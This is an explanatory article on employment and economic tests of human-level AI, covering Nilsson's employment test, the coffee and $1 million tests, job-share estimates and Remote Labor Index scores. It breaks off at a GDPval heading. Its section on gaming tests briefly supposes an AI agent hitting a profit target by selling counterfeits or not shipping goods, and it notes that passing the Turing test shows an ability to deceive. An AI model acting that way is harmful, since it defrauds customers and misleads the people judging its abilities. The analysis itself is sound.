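# Employment and economic tests of human-level AI

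## Why work was proposed as a test in place of conversation

Employment and economic tests of human-level AI are proposals to judge a machine by the work it can do. They are alternatives to the older Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge conversing with it in text cannot reliably tell it from a person. Human-level AI means a machine with roughly the range of abilities a person has, which many researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

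*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of the assumptions behind talk of AGI, discusses three proposals that come up often. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed the employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can acceptably perform. The coffee test, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes a cup of coffee, grew out of a 2007 remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months with little human help.

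### The Turing test and the complaint against it

Alan Turing described his test in 1950 as an "imitation game". A human interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes. Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think, which leads to arguments about definitions, with one that an experiment could settle.

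Large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, can now pass the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 people and analysed 1,023 games, most of them lasting four or five minutes. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, interrogators judged it to be the human, over the real person in the same game, 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time. A later experiment in Finnish, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), had a similar result, though with only 36 games. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three.

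In the few minutes they had, the interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts mostly concerned style and the flow of the conversation. Passing under these conditions is good evidence that a system can chat like a stranger online, but weak evidence of most other abilities.

In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Suleyman said the Turing test "doesn't tell us anything about what the system can do or understand." A month later, his essay *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) distinguished what an AI can say from what it can achieve in the world, and called for a test of the second. Eighteen years earlier, Nilsson had reasoned that people do jobs, so a machine at the human level should be able to do them too. In the passage that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reprints,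 he explicitly suggested replacing Turing's test with his own. Wozniak only doubted that anyone would ever build the robot he described. The AGI researchers Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) turned his doubt into an equivalent of the Turing test for machines with bodies, in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*.

Steve Newman's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2023), an essay on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, raises the further objection that a short chat between strangers leaves out any question that depends on shared background, such as how a company should change its product plans after a rival's announcement. Much paid work consists of answering such questions. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes the more general point that what a machine can do is separate from whether it can think, and that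 what it can do is easier to measure and matters more for judging its effects.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test in 1998, arguing that nothing could win the imitation game fairly without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things, so conversation could serve as a test of them all. The 2025 result challenges that claim, although a defender can reasonably reply that four minutes of small talk is not the severe examination Dennett had in mind. Jones and Bergen make the narrower argument that, whatever the test shows about intelligence, it measures whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing, which bears directly on jobs that consist of talking.

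*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a test that Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calls the Economic Turing Test. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and it passes if the employer hires it. Mann would say that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, has arrived once AI can pass this test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

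### What an operational definition has to fix

All of these tests are attempts at an operational definition, which replaces a vague idea with a procedure whose result anyone can observe. AGI needs one because people use the word for different things, which explains much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). OpenAI's charter of 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but this doesn't specify which work counts or who does the comparing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, rates the charter's wording as only partly measurable, because the measurement would be enormous and people would contest it. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) instead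 sets out a framework of cognitive abilities to measure.

Any test of human-level AI has to specify the tasks, the pass mark, the help allowed, and what we can infer from a pass. The Turing test shows how much each of these choices matters.

- The task in Jones and Bergen's version was five minutes of open-ended text chat. For the $100,000 Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing test competition, the expected task was a 30-minute conversation in which the program also had to interpret sound and images.
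- Their pass mark was a win rate not significantly below 50%. This is an awkward kind of mark, since interrogators who guess at random would also produce it. ELIZA was in the experiment for this reason: interrogators did spot ELIZA, so they were not merely guessing.
- The help was the persona. Without those instructions GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73% to 36%.
- As for the inference, Turing hoped for a verdict on intelligence, while Jones and Bergen claim evidence that a system can stand in for a person in conversation, and can deceive. The same result supports their claim much better than it supports his.

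In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, listed four operational definitions of AGI in MIRI's *What is AGI?*. He put them "in (apparent) increasing order of difficulty": the Turing test in its Loebner Prize form, the coffee test, the robot college student test, and the employment test. The robot college student test comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who said in 2012 that he would accept a machine as an AGI when it could enrol in a human university, take classes in the same way as people do, and get its degree. Muehlhauser qualified more than one step in the ordering with "probably". He leaned towards Nilsson's employment test as his own working definition, and expected to replace it within twenty years as AGI drew nearer.

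In 2005 the computer scientist Paul Cohen set out what makes a good challenge for AI research, since even a clear definition can be of little use to the people trying to meet it. He thought the goal should be slightly out of reach, with a graded series of steps leading to it so that each year's system can build on the last. Success should be simple to state, and scoring should be transparent and, where possible, objective and easy to repeat. Developers should also be able to learn from a failed attempt what went wrong. Cohen wanted breadth before quality, and preferred a program that does many things poorly to one that does a single thing brilliantly.

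He thought the Turing test fell short of these standards. A program either passed or failed, and failing was like getting a rejection letter after a job interview, with no hint of how to do better next time. One of his alternatives was to have a program write a five-page report on any subject, a task it could attempt straight away and improve at year by year. A few years later Laird, Wray and colleagues added, in *Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems*, that the Turing test was informal, imprecise and not designed for replication, and that no major project pursuing human-level AI used it.

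The economic tests meet Cohen's criteria unevenly. Nilsson's test, which measures the fraction of jobs a machine can do, is broad and gives partial credit. When a robot fails to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, observers can see whether it failed at the cupboard or at the coffee machine. A final bank balance is the easiest result to score, but an engineer can learn very little from a balance of $60,000 about what to fix.

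### Capability, deployment and impact

Nilsson's list of example jobs includes "dishwasher", and the kitchen appliance of the same name illustrates the difference between three ideas that arguments about AI and work tend to confuse. Capability is what a system can do, such as get plates clean. Deployment is whether anyone uses it for that. A household may not buy a dishwasher, or may buy one and still wash up by hand. Impact is what the use changes. A family with a dishwasher may spend less time in the kitchen, or may dirty more plates.

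Machines may be able to do a task years before employers use them for it. Newman lists some reasons: the task may be part of a larger job that no machine can fully do, employers may be slow to adapt or hesitant to trust an unfamiliar system, and the law may require a licensed person. He therefore regards the number of displaced workers as a lagging indicator, which changes well after the machines have become good enough to do the work.

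A technology can also have economic impact without human-level ability. The iPhone has generated billions of dollars in economic value without being generally intelligent, so *A Definition of AGI* (2025) distinguishes human-level AI from economically valuable AI. Ernest Davis, in a contribution for the OECD, gives a reason to expect such cases. A new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. A dishwasher, for example, does not wash dishes the way a person does. Comparing a technology with human ability may therefore not show how useful it is.

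*Levels of AGI* proposes that a test of AGI measure capability, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary lists "Focus on Potential, not Deployment" as one of six principles. OpenAI's definition is harder to classify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that definitions of this kind mix a claim about ability with the economics of deployment, since a system has to be cheaper than a worker as well as good enough. It also gives the best defence of such definitions, that they measure what society cares about. Capability is difficult to test in practice because people find it hard to agree on what a system could do at work until someone has used it there.

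### Five ways to game a test

Gaming a test means passing it without the ability that its designer wanted it to reveal. Five kinds matter for the tests of work.

The oldest worry is that a system could pass with a narrow solution built for the test. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but, as Adams and colleagues note, it could not apply that skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. A long list of tasks doesn't necessarily prevent this, because engineers can write a separate program for each task and add a switch that selects the right one, which Adams and colleagues call the "big switch statement" approach. Laird and colleagues suggest measuring how much extra knowledge, training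 or re-engineering a system needs before it can do a new task. Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead, Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) raised the same worry about Suleyman's proposal, suggesting half in jest that a spreadsheet script which studied mutual funds might pass, and adding that by the same measure most people aren't intelligent either.

Hidden human help is harder to spot from outside. Tes' *The 'robot brain' that could win a place at university* reported on a Japanese program that had earned surprisingly good marks on university entrance questions, and mentioned further down that people had helped it decode the questions. Help is acceptable in itself, and Suleyman allows a person to approve certain steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. It becomes a problem when observers credit the machine with work that people did, so the rules have to list the permitted help and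 the report of the result has to disclose all the help given.

A program can pass an economic test by luck if enough copies are run. Suppose a trading program has a 2% chance of multiplying its money tenfold. If a hundred independent copies are run, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Anyone who reports only the winner can then claim a pass without having shown any skill. Jones and Bergen avoided this problem by trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study, then retesting the best performers on new games under hypotheses they had registered in advance.

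A developer can also redefine the task to suit the machine. In 2017 a robot named Bina48 took a 16-week university course in the philosophy of love, and Axios' *This robot went to college* introduced it as apparently the world's first robot college student. It joined class discussions by Skype, according to MediaPost's *Robot Completes College Course*. Taking one course by video link is much easier than earning the degree Goertzel's test requires. A definition can also replace ability with profit. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which OpenAI achieves AGI only when it develops systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet that figure with a very popular product that falls well short of human-level ability, or miss it with a machine that can do everything.

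Finally, a system can pass such a test by breaking the law. Suleyman's 2023 instruction set an amount, a deadline and a retail web platform to trade on, but did not mention the law. By January 2026 he was asking whether an agent could "legally" turn $100,000 into $1 million (Agarwal, 2026, *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*). Without that condition, an agent could reach the sum by selling counterfeits or taking payment for goods it never shipped, which would not show that it can run a business.

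## Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson set out the employment test in his 2005 article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". He proposed that, until then, researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably. In *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence* (2010), a history of the field, he explained that by "jobs" he meant every kind of paid work, from unskilled labour to management.

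### The list of jobs

Nilsson took a sample of 22 job titles from America's Job Bank, a US government website that advertised vacancies. They include meeting planner, computer programmer, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson (2008) put the whole list at more than 1,500 jobs in the slides of a Stanford lecture, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*. The Foresight Institute observed that some of the jobs take years of training while others are open to almost anyone, and that one of them, maid and housekeeping cleaner, already includes the coffee test.

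At least eight of the 22 jobs, such as dishwasher, farm worker and small engine repairer, consist mostly of physical work. Software without a robot body could therefore do at most 14 of them, or 64%, however intelligent it was.

Nilsson expected some of his colleagues to call the test far too difficult because nobody would ever automate all of those jobs. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, and added, "After all, humans do all of those things." This is a good reply if "human-level" refers to what people can do collectively, but a weaker one if it refers to what one person can do, since no one person works as a geographer, a roofer's helper and a marriage counsellor.

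Pat Hayes and Ken Ford, of the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, raised the opposite objection, that matching people was in some ways too modest a goal because programs already outperformed people in many areas. They also saw little need for it, since there is no shortage of humans. Nilsson answered that employers will always want machines that cost less than workers, and that scientists will go on building models of the mind to understand it. The economic part of his answer is slightly at odds with his own test, which leaves out the machine's cost.

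*Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) criticises Nilsson for counting only visible, paid jobs and ignoring unpaid and hidden labour, including the labour that goes into AI systems. If a machine took over a proofreader's job while people in another country quietly corrected its mistakes, its score would rise by one job even though people still did part of the work. Nilsson's test could meet this objection by requiring developers to disclose such help, but his definition contains no such rule.

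### Jobs that machines could do

Nilsson then relaxed the definition, in a passage that Muehlhauser quoted for MIRI. He wrote that "we can finesse the matter of whether or not human jobs are actually automated", and that it is enough to test whether we can automate them.

His reason was that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, "just as manufacturing buggy whips did". The makers of these whips lost their trade because people stopped using horse-drawn carriages, whether or not a machine could have done their work. A count of lost jobs would therefore credit machines with some jobs that vanished for other reasons. It would also miss jobs that machines could already do but employers still give to people.

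Under the amendment, the employment test measures capability rather than deployment. Nilsson kept to this view in 2010, when he wrote that human-level AI implies at least "knowing how to build" machines that can do what we now pay people to do. Capability is harder to observe than deployment, however. Official statistics show how many proofreaders have work, but without a trial we can only guess whether a machine could replace them.

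### One system that learns its jobs

Nilsson wanted engineers to pass his test by building "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, rather than by writing a separate program for each one. Such a system would begin with a limited but still extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning. Adams and colleagues used the passage in which he argued for this as the starting point for their own roadmap.

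He had held this view for at least a decade. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described how AI had moved away from its early goal of general problem-solving and towards programs that were highly skilled in one narrow area. He hoped that the field was about to turn back, and expected general systems, which he called "habile", to use the narrow programs as tools. Many present-day AI agents have roughly this form, with a single language model that decides what to do and a scaffold, the software around it, that lets it call a search engine or run code.

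There is also a practical argument for educable systems. *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) points out that a method capable of human-level performance in any field may still matter little to the economy if experts have to spend a long time adapting it to each one. If ten engineers needed a year to build the program for one job, 1,500 jobs would take 15,000 engineer-years, and some of the jobs would have changed before the engineers finished. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011, had this problem. According to Adams and colleagues, people would have had to reprogram much of it and score the relevant data by hand to move it into insurance or call-centre work. They compared this to performing brain surgery on a person before each new kind of task.

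Nilsson had already described an educable worker in a challenge he set in 1996 and reprinted in his 2010 history. In the challenge, a robot runs errands in an office building that nobody has adapted for robots. The people who work there know what the robot can sense and move, and may ask it to do anything that seems reasonable given those abilities. They may instruct and train it, but nobody may program it after it leaves the factory, and it has to stay on the job for a year. Nilsson thought the builders could not anticipate every request, so the robot would have to plan, and to learn some tasks they had never thought of.

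Nilsson favoured building such a system by teaching it in stages. He cited Turing's 1950 suggestion that researchers write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He also cited Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, who argued in 1961 that a learning system needs a graded sequence of problems, each within reach of the methods it learned from the one before.

### The big switch objection

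A high score doesn't guarantee that the machine is educable. A company could score 100% with the "big switch" that Adams and colleagues warned about, by writing a narrow program for each of the 1,500 jobs. Muehlhauser imagined a similar "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow algorithms into one system. It would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. He admitted that the same is true of most people, apart from the word "superhuman", but the Kludge AI would lack the ability to apply what it learned in one area to another.

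Muehlhauser gives the driverless car as an example of a narrow solution to a real job. He wrote in 2013 that a researcher in the 1960s might well have taken a car as capable as Google's to be a sign of AGI. Google achieved this with what he called "cheats", such as mapping almost every road and car park in the country in high precision beforehand. A driving job automated this way would still count towards Nilsson's fraction.

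Adams and colleagues offered a reply, though not a refutation. They did not rule out that human intelligence is itself something like a big switch, but they declined to encourage that approach. Their main point was that a good set of tasks includes many that call for learning and generalisation. If developers still used a switch, it would have to choose between programs that could each do a great deal of learning, and so the trick would no longer be cheap. They made two further recommendations:

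- The tasks should be fairly broad families, in surroundings that the developers do not know in advance. A system might have to cope with an arbitrary preschool or textbook, for example, and not one that the organisers had announced.
- New tasks should not require anyone to reprogram the system. It may change its own structure as much as it likes, as long as no programmer does it.

This works for tests that contain surprises. Nilsson's list of job titles contains none, because anyone can read it and prepare for each title. The length of the list makes the big switch laborious to build, but not impossible.

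If a switch with 1,500 programs behind it did every job in the economy, employers would hardly care at first how it worked. Nilsson's remark about buggy whips suggests why they would care before long. Jobs disappear and new ones replace them. A person who loses one job can learn another, and so can an educable system, but the collection of narrow programs can't do a new job until engineers write a program for it. A simple way to tell the two kinds of system apart would be to test them on jobs that came into existence after their developers had finished building them.

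### What the fraction leaves open

Measuring "the fraction of these jobs that can be acceptably performed" requires deciding how to count jobs. For example, in a town with 100 workers in four occupations, machines might be able to do the work of the programmers and the proofreaders but not that of the other two groups.

| Job | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Can machines do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
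| Shop assistant | 50 | $30,000 | $1,500,000 | No |
| Home aide | 30 | $30,000 | $900,000 | No |
| Programmer | 15 | $120,000 | $1,800,000 | Yes |
| Proofreader | 5 | $50,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| All jobs | 100 | | $4,450,000 | |

Machines can do the work of two of the town's four job titles (50%). Those jobs employ 20 of the 100 workers (20%) and account for $2,050,000 of the $4,450,000 in total pay (46%).

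Nilsson's wording fits the count by title best, because he worked from a list of titles. That count is also the easiest to distort. If the local job centre listed web programmers separately from other programmers, the share would rise from 50% to 60% without any change in what machines can do. A count by workers measures how many people could lose their jobs to machines, and a count by wages measures how much of the town's payroll machines could replace.

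Measuring by wages has its own problem, because AI can change the wages. If competition from AI pushes programmers' pay down to $60,000, the share by wages falls from 46% to 32%, so progress appears to reverse because the machines are succeeding. If the programmers and proofreaders leave their trades altogether, the town has only two job titles left, machines can do neither, and all three fractions drop to zero. Tracking the measure over the years therefore requires fixing the list of jobs and the wages at a starting date.

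The choice of jobs matters as much as the weights. Instead of using the whole list, the robotics researcher Rodney Brooks chose two specific applications as his mark of general intelligence, and admitted he could just as well have chosen others. This makes the goal concrete, but a developer who knows the two jobs can build a system just for them.

"Acceptably" is even vaguer. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) includes a fairly careful attempt to define it, in a prompt for estimating how far AI could do tasks from O\*NET, a US database that describes what each occupation involves. Under the prompt's definition, AI completes part of a task independently if it does that part from start to finish "to an acceptable professional standard" and no person has to do or redo it. A person may briefly check the work, but a draft that a person must substantially revise does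 not count. This specifies how much human help is allowed, but someone still has to judge what is "acceptable". Benchmarks such as the Remote Labor Index and GDPval avoid this problem by having people compare the machine's work with a professional's.

The same prompt distinguishes between what AI can complete and where people keep an advantage. People keep an advantage where they do the work more effectively, where the law or an institution requires a person, or where the work loses its value if AI does it. Marriage counsellors, who are on Nilsson's list, might keep their jobs for any of these reasons. If a machine gives equally good advice but couples don't want advice from a machine, it's unclear whether the machine performs the job acceptably.

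Average quality can also hide rare disasters. *Modeling Progress in AI* describes a system that beats people in almost all cases but fails catastrophically in the rest, in ways a person never would. A company that fears lawsuits would not use it. For example, a robot might give patients the right medicine more reliably than a home aide does, but occasionally give a lethal dose. Its average score would be high, but no employer would use it.

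The definition leaves out cost. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, distinguishes a machine that reaches the human level at any price from one that is cheap enough to replace a person, and thinks it is hard to infer how much time might pass between the two. In the town above, a robot that could do everything a home aide does for $200,000 a year would raise the share of workers whose jobs machines can do from 20% to 50% if price is ignored. If the robot has to compete with a wage of $30,000, the share stays at 20%. Nilsson's amendment gives the higher figure because it concerns only the capability to automate, although his own account of why people would build such machines depends on the price.

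The test also needs a way to count jobs that machines can do only in part. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* describes a common method, in which researchers break each job into tasks and treat the occupation as replaceable once the share of tasks that computers can perform passes "a somewhat arbitrary performance threshold". Suppose machines can do 60% of a shop assistant's tasks. If the threshold is 50%, all the shop assistants count as replaceable and the town's share by workers is 70%. If the threshold is 80%, none of them count and the share is 20%. Counting them in proportion to the tasks machines can do gives a share of 50%.

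Counting in proportion seems the fairest of the three, but it still depends on a complete list of tasks. The same paper points out that all jobs have aspects that nobody notices. A shop assistant's written duties probably don't include calming an angry customer or spotting that an elderly regular hasn't come in this week.

### Vocational exams

Muehlhauser suggested making the test more definite by replacing the employer's judgement with exams. A standard list would name economically important jobs, each with its own vocational exam. For lorry drivers, this could be the written and driving tests for a US commercial driver's licence. The machine's score would be its performance across all the exams.

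The proposal has several advantages. Exams already exist for many trades, their pass marks are public, and a machine can take one without anybody losing a job. A pass-or-fail result also leaves no doubt about whether the whole job or only part of it counts.

Muehlhauser worried that his version was a bit "unfair", because he doubted that any single human could pass such exams for a long list of jobs. He answered that many unusually skilled people might pass all or nearly all of them if they could spend a lifetime training for each, and that an AGI with near-perfect memory, faster thinking and no need for sleep should be able to teach itself all the skills much more quickly. The test therefore compares an AI with what a person could learn given enough time, which fits Nilsson's wish for an educable system better than a comparison with what any person already knows.

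Even so, passing the test takes more than human-level ability in an ordinary sense of the term. AI Impacts notes that if "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every skill, the first machine to qualify will be much better than people at many of them. It also describes a looser sense, in which a human-level machine is competitive with a person but has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills. By that standard, a machine could be human-level long before it passed every exam on Muehlhauser's list.

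Exams also measure less in a machine than in a person. Davis warns that educational and vocational tests were developed to distinguish between people, or to judge whether a person is fit for something, and that the results can mislead when the candidate is an AI. A lorry driving exam, for example, has no need to check that the candidate will recognise a child's ball rolling into the road and guess that a child may follow it, because nearly every person can do this. A machine may pass the same exam without that ability.

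### Later definitions built on paid work

Nilsson's test changed as others adopted it. In a 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, the employment test requires a machine to do "an economically important job" at least as well as people in that job. This is a higher standard of quality than Nilsson's, since he required only acceptable work, but it requires far less breadth, since one job is enough. A pocket calculator would arguably pass, because until the middle of the twentieth century "computer" was the title of a person who did calculations for a living.

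*Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) groups Nilsson's test with other "pragmatic" accounts of intelligence, in which a machine counts as generally intelligent once it makes people obsolete in most of the practical things they do. OpenAI's charter gives a similar account, with its standard of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". It replaces Nilsson's fraction with a single threshold, "most", and requires machines to do better work than people, not just acceptable work. "Economically valuable" suggests a count by wages, though the charter doesn't spell this out. The machines in the example town would fall short on that count, at 46%, and on the other two as well, since even 50% of the titles isn't most of them.

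Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, proposed a different test in *Testing System Intelligence* (2023). A system passes his replacement test if it can successfully replace another system, such as a person, that performs a given task in a given context. A program might therefore replace the proofreader of a parish newsletter but fail to replace the proofreader of drug labels. Because the test doesn't total results across a list of jobs, it avoids the problem of how to weight them, but it also gives no single figure for how close machines are to the human level.

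In Ben Mann's Economic Turing Test, employers decide whether to hire an agent without knowing that it is an AI. Mann explained in a 2025 interview on *Lenny's Podcast* that the employer first takes the agent on for a trial period of a month or perhaps three. He proposed running the test over a basket of jobs, as economists track inflation with a basket of goods, and would consider AI transformative once agents passed the test for half of the basket, weighted by money.

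This addresses two of the gaps in Nilsson's definition. "Acceptable" means that someone who pays for the work wants more of it, and the employer can take the price into account. But a three-month trial may be too short to reveal a failure that happens once in five years. Secrecy also limits the test to jobs that people can do remotely. No employer would mistake a robot home aide for a person, and in the example town the home aides and shop assistants earn 54% of all wages. If the trial has to be blind, machines could never reach Mann's halfway mark there. The result also depends on pay. If programmers' pay rose from $120,000 to about $143,000, the machines' share would rise from 46% to 50%, and the town would count as having transformative AI even though the machines had not improved.

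The choice among these definitions also changes the forecast date for human-level AI. A forecaster could say that machines already do half of the example town's job titles acceptably, but would have to name a later year for when they will outperform people at most of its paid work.

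## Measuring the share of paid work that AI can do

Researchers have estimated Nilsson's fraction in two ways. One is to ask experts which jobs machines could do, which can cover a whole economy but yields only opinions. The other is to give AI systems samples of paid work and have people judge the results, which produces firmer evidence, but only about work that fits into a test.

### Estimates from expert opinion

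The best-known estimate comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013) by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne, both at the University of Oxford. They took 702 occupations from O\*NET and, with other machine learning researchers, hand-labelled 70 they felt sure about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

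They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Its inputs were nine O\*NET ratings of abilities that Frey and Osborne expected machines to lack for longest, such as dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. After training on the 70 examples, the classifier estimated each occupation's probability of automation. Frey and Osborne counted occupations with a probability above 70% as high-risk, and these employed 47% of US workers.

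Frey and Osborne estimated that machines could take over the jobs of 47% of workers within perhaps a decade or two. Many people read this as a forecast of job losses, but Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs employers would automate.

Some of the probabilities now look wrong. Among the jobs on Nilsson's list, dishwashers got 77% and computer programmers 48%. Graphic designers got only 8%, because their work requires originality. Since then, AI has come much further in programming and logo design than robots have in restaurant kitchens. If the researchers are wrong about which abilities machines will lack, the classifier can't correct the error and spreads it across all 702 occupations.

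In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. One bookkeeper may work alone on the accounts all day, while another spends half the day with clients. When they used survey data on what individual workers did, the estimated share of US jobs at high risk fell to 9%.

US employment grew by more than 20 million between 2013 and 2025. This shows that an estimate of "automatable" jobs is a poor guide to how many people will have work. It doesn't refute Frey and Osborne's estimate, since employers may be slow to use machines and new jobs appear.

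Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in US jobs, which take up 34% of working hours, though mostly in limited settings. Together, robots and language models could do some version of about 80% of job tasks, weighted by working time. But robots are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%.

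The estimates of 9%, 47% and 80% for the same economy differ partly because the technology improved, but mostly because the researchers counted different things. For example, a robot that can do a task only in a tidy, controlled warehouse counts towards Anthropic's 80%, but an employer with an untidy warehouse wouldn't consider its work acceptable.

### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects to do. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and the data company Scale AI assembled 240 projects in 23 categories. In total, the projects had taken professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000.

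Each project consists of a client's brief, the files needed to do the work, and a professional's finished work. One brief asks for five short 3D animations of a pair of earbuds, based on photographs. Another asks for three designs for a bathroom and six furniture layouts for the flat around it. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The freelancers supplied these figures.

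The researchers paid 358 experienced freelancers from the online marketplace Upwork an average of $41 per project for samples of past work. They started with 550 of these projects, removed those that were incomplete or unsuitable, and replaced clients' names and logos with invented ones. They also collected a few dozen projects from elsewhere.

Before collecting anything, they had ruled out whole categories of work:

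- physical work, such as local photography
- work with clients or in teams, such as tutoring, customer service and project management
- work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results
- work that evaluators could not view in a web browser, such as desktop software
- most legal work, because the files contain personal information
- content writing and similar categories, because AI could already do many of these projects

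The last exclusion makes sense for a benchmark meant to track progress, since projects that every system can do would reveal little, but it also lowers the score. Most of the other exclusions probably raise the score, because they remove work that would be difficult or impossible for an AI agent. The score is therefore the share of these 240 projects that AI can do, not the share of all freelance work.

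#### How people judge the work

Three evaluators read each project's brief, look at the professional's work, and then compare the AI's work with it. The lowest of three ratings means a reasonable client would not accept the AI's work. The middle rating means the work meets the brief as well as the professional's does and a client would accept it. The highest means it is also better overall than the professional's. The majority decides the rating, and the automation rate is the share of projects that get one of the top two ratings.

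Mazeika and colleagues decided against a detailed checklist for each project because a design can satisfy every item and still look amateurish. They told evaluators to allow the AI the same minor flaws as the professional. Evaluators had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 on average, which was enough because most of the AI's failures were obvious.

The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when almost every project fails. Two people who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. The researchers' later checks are better evidence of reliability. They reviewed every project that evaluators had passed, and re-examined 50 randomly chosen comparisons without finding any in which evaluators had wrongly preferred the professional's work. With a sample of 50, they could be 95% confident that such errors affected no more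 than 5.8% of comparisons. That margin is wide relative to the top score of 2.5%, since the true figure could have been as high as 8%.

#### Scores from October 2025 to November 2026

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

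At launch, Mazeika and colleagues tested six agents, and none did better than Manus, a general-purpose AI agent. Its six successes were mostly small projects, worth $1,720 together, or 1.2% of the total value. Weighting projects by value would therefore have halved its score.

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The first published score for Fable 5 was 16.1%, but according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

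In the latest leaderboard, dated 10 November 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Opus 5.5 scored 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%, according to *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The Center for AI Safety says the top score doubles every three months, which fits the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. The trend can't last, since two more doublings would take the score past 100%. The recent pace also depends on Fable 5.2, without which the best score would have risen only from 15.8% to 21.3% since July.

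Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page lists the official scores without confidence intervals. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one project.

#### What the agents do well and badly

The agents' early successes were mostly in audio and images, such as separating a singer's voice from the music or making a logo. They also did well at writing reports, collecting data from websites, and coding interactive charts. The failures were often crude. At launch, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. One agent delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one, and in some architecture projects the house changed from one 3D view to the next.

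By July the failures were subtler. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring much better than earlier models had, but the rounded prongs that hold the stone still looked unprofessional. By November, according to Welingelichte Kringen, the hardest projects were still those with many files that have to fit together, such as a building plan.

### GDPval

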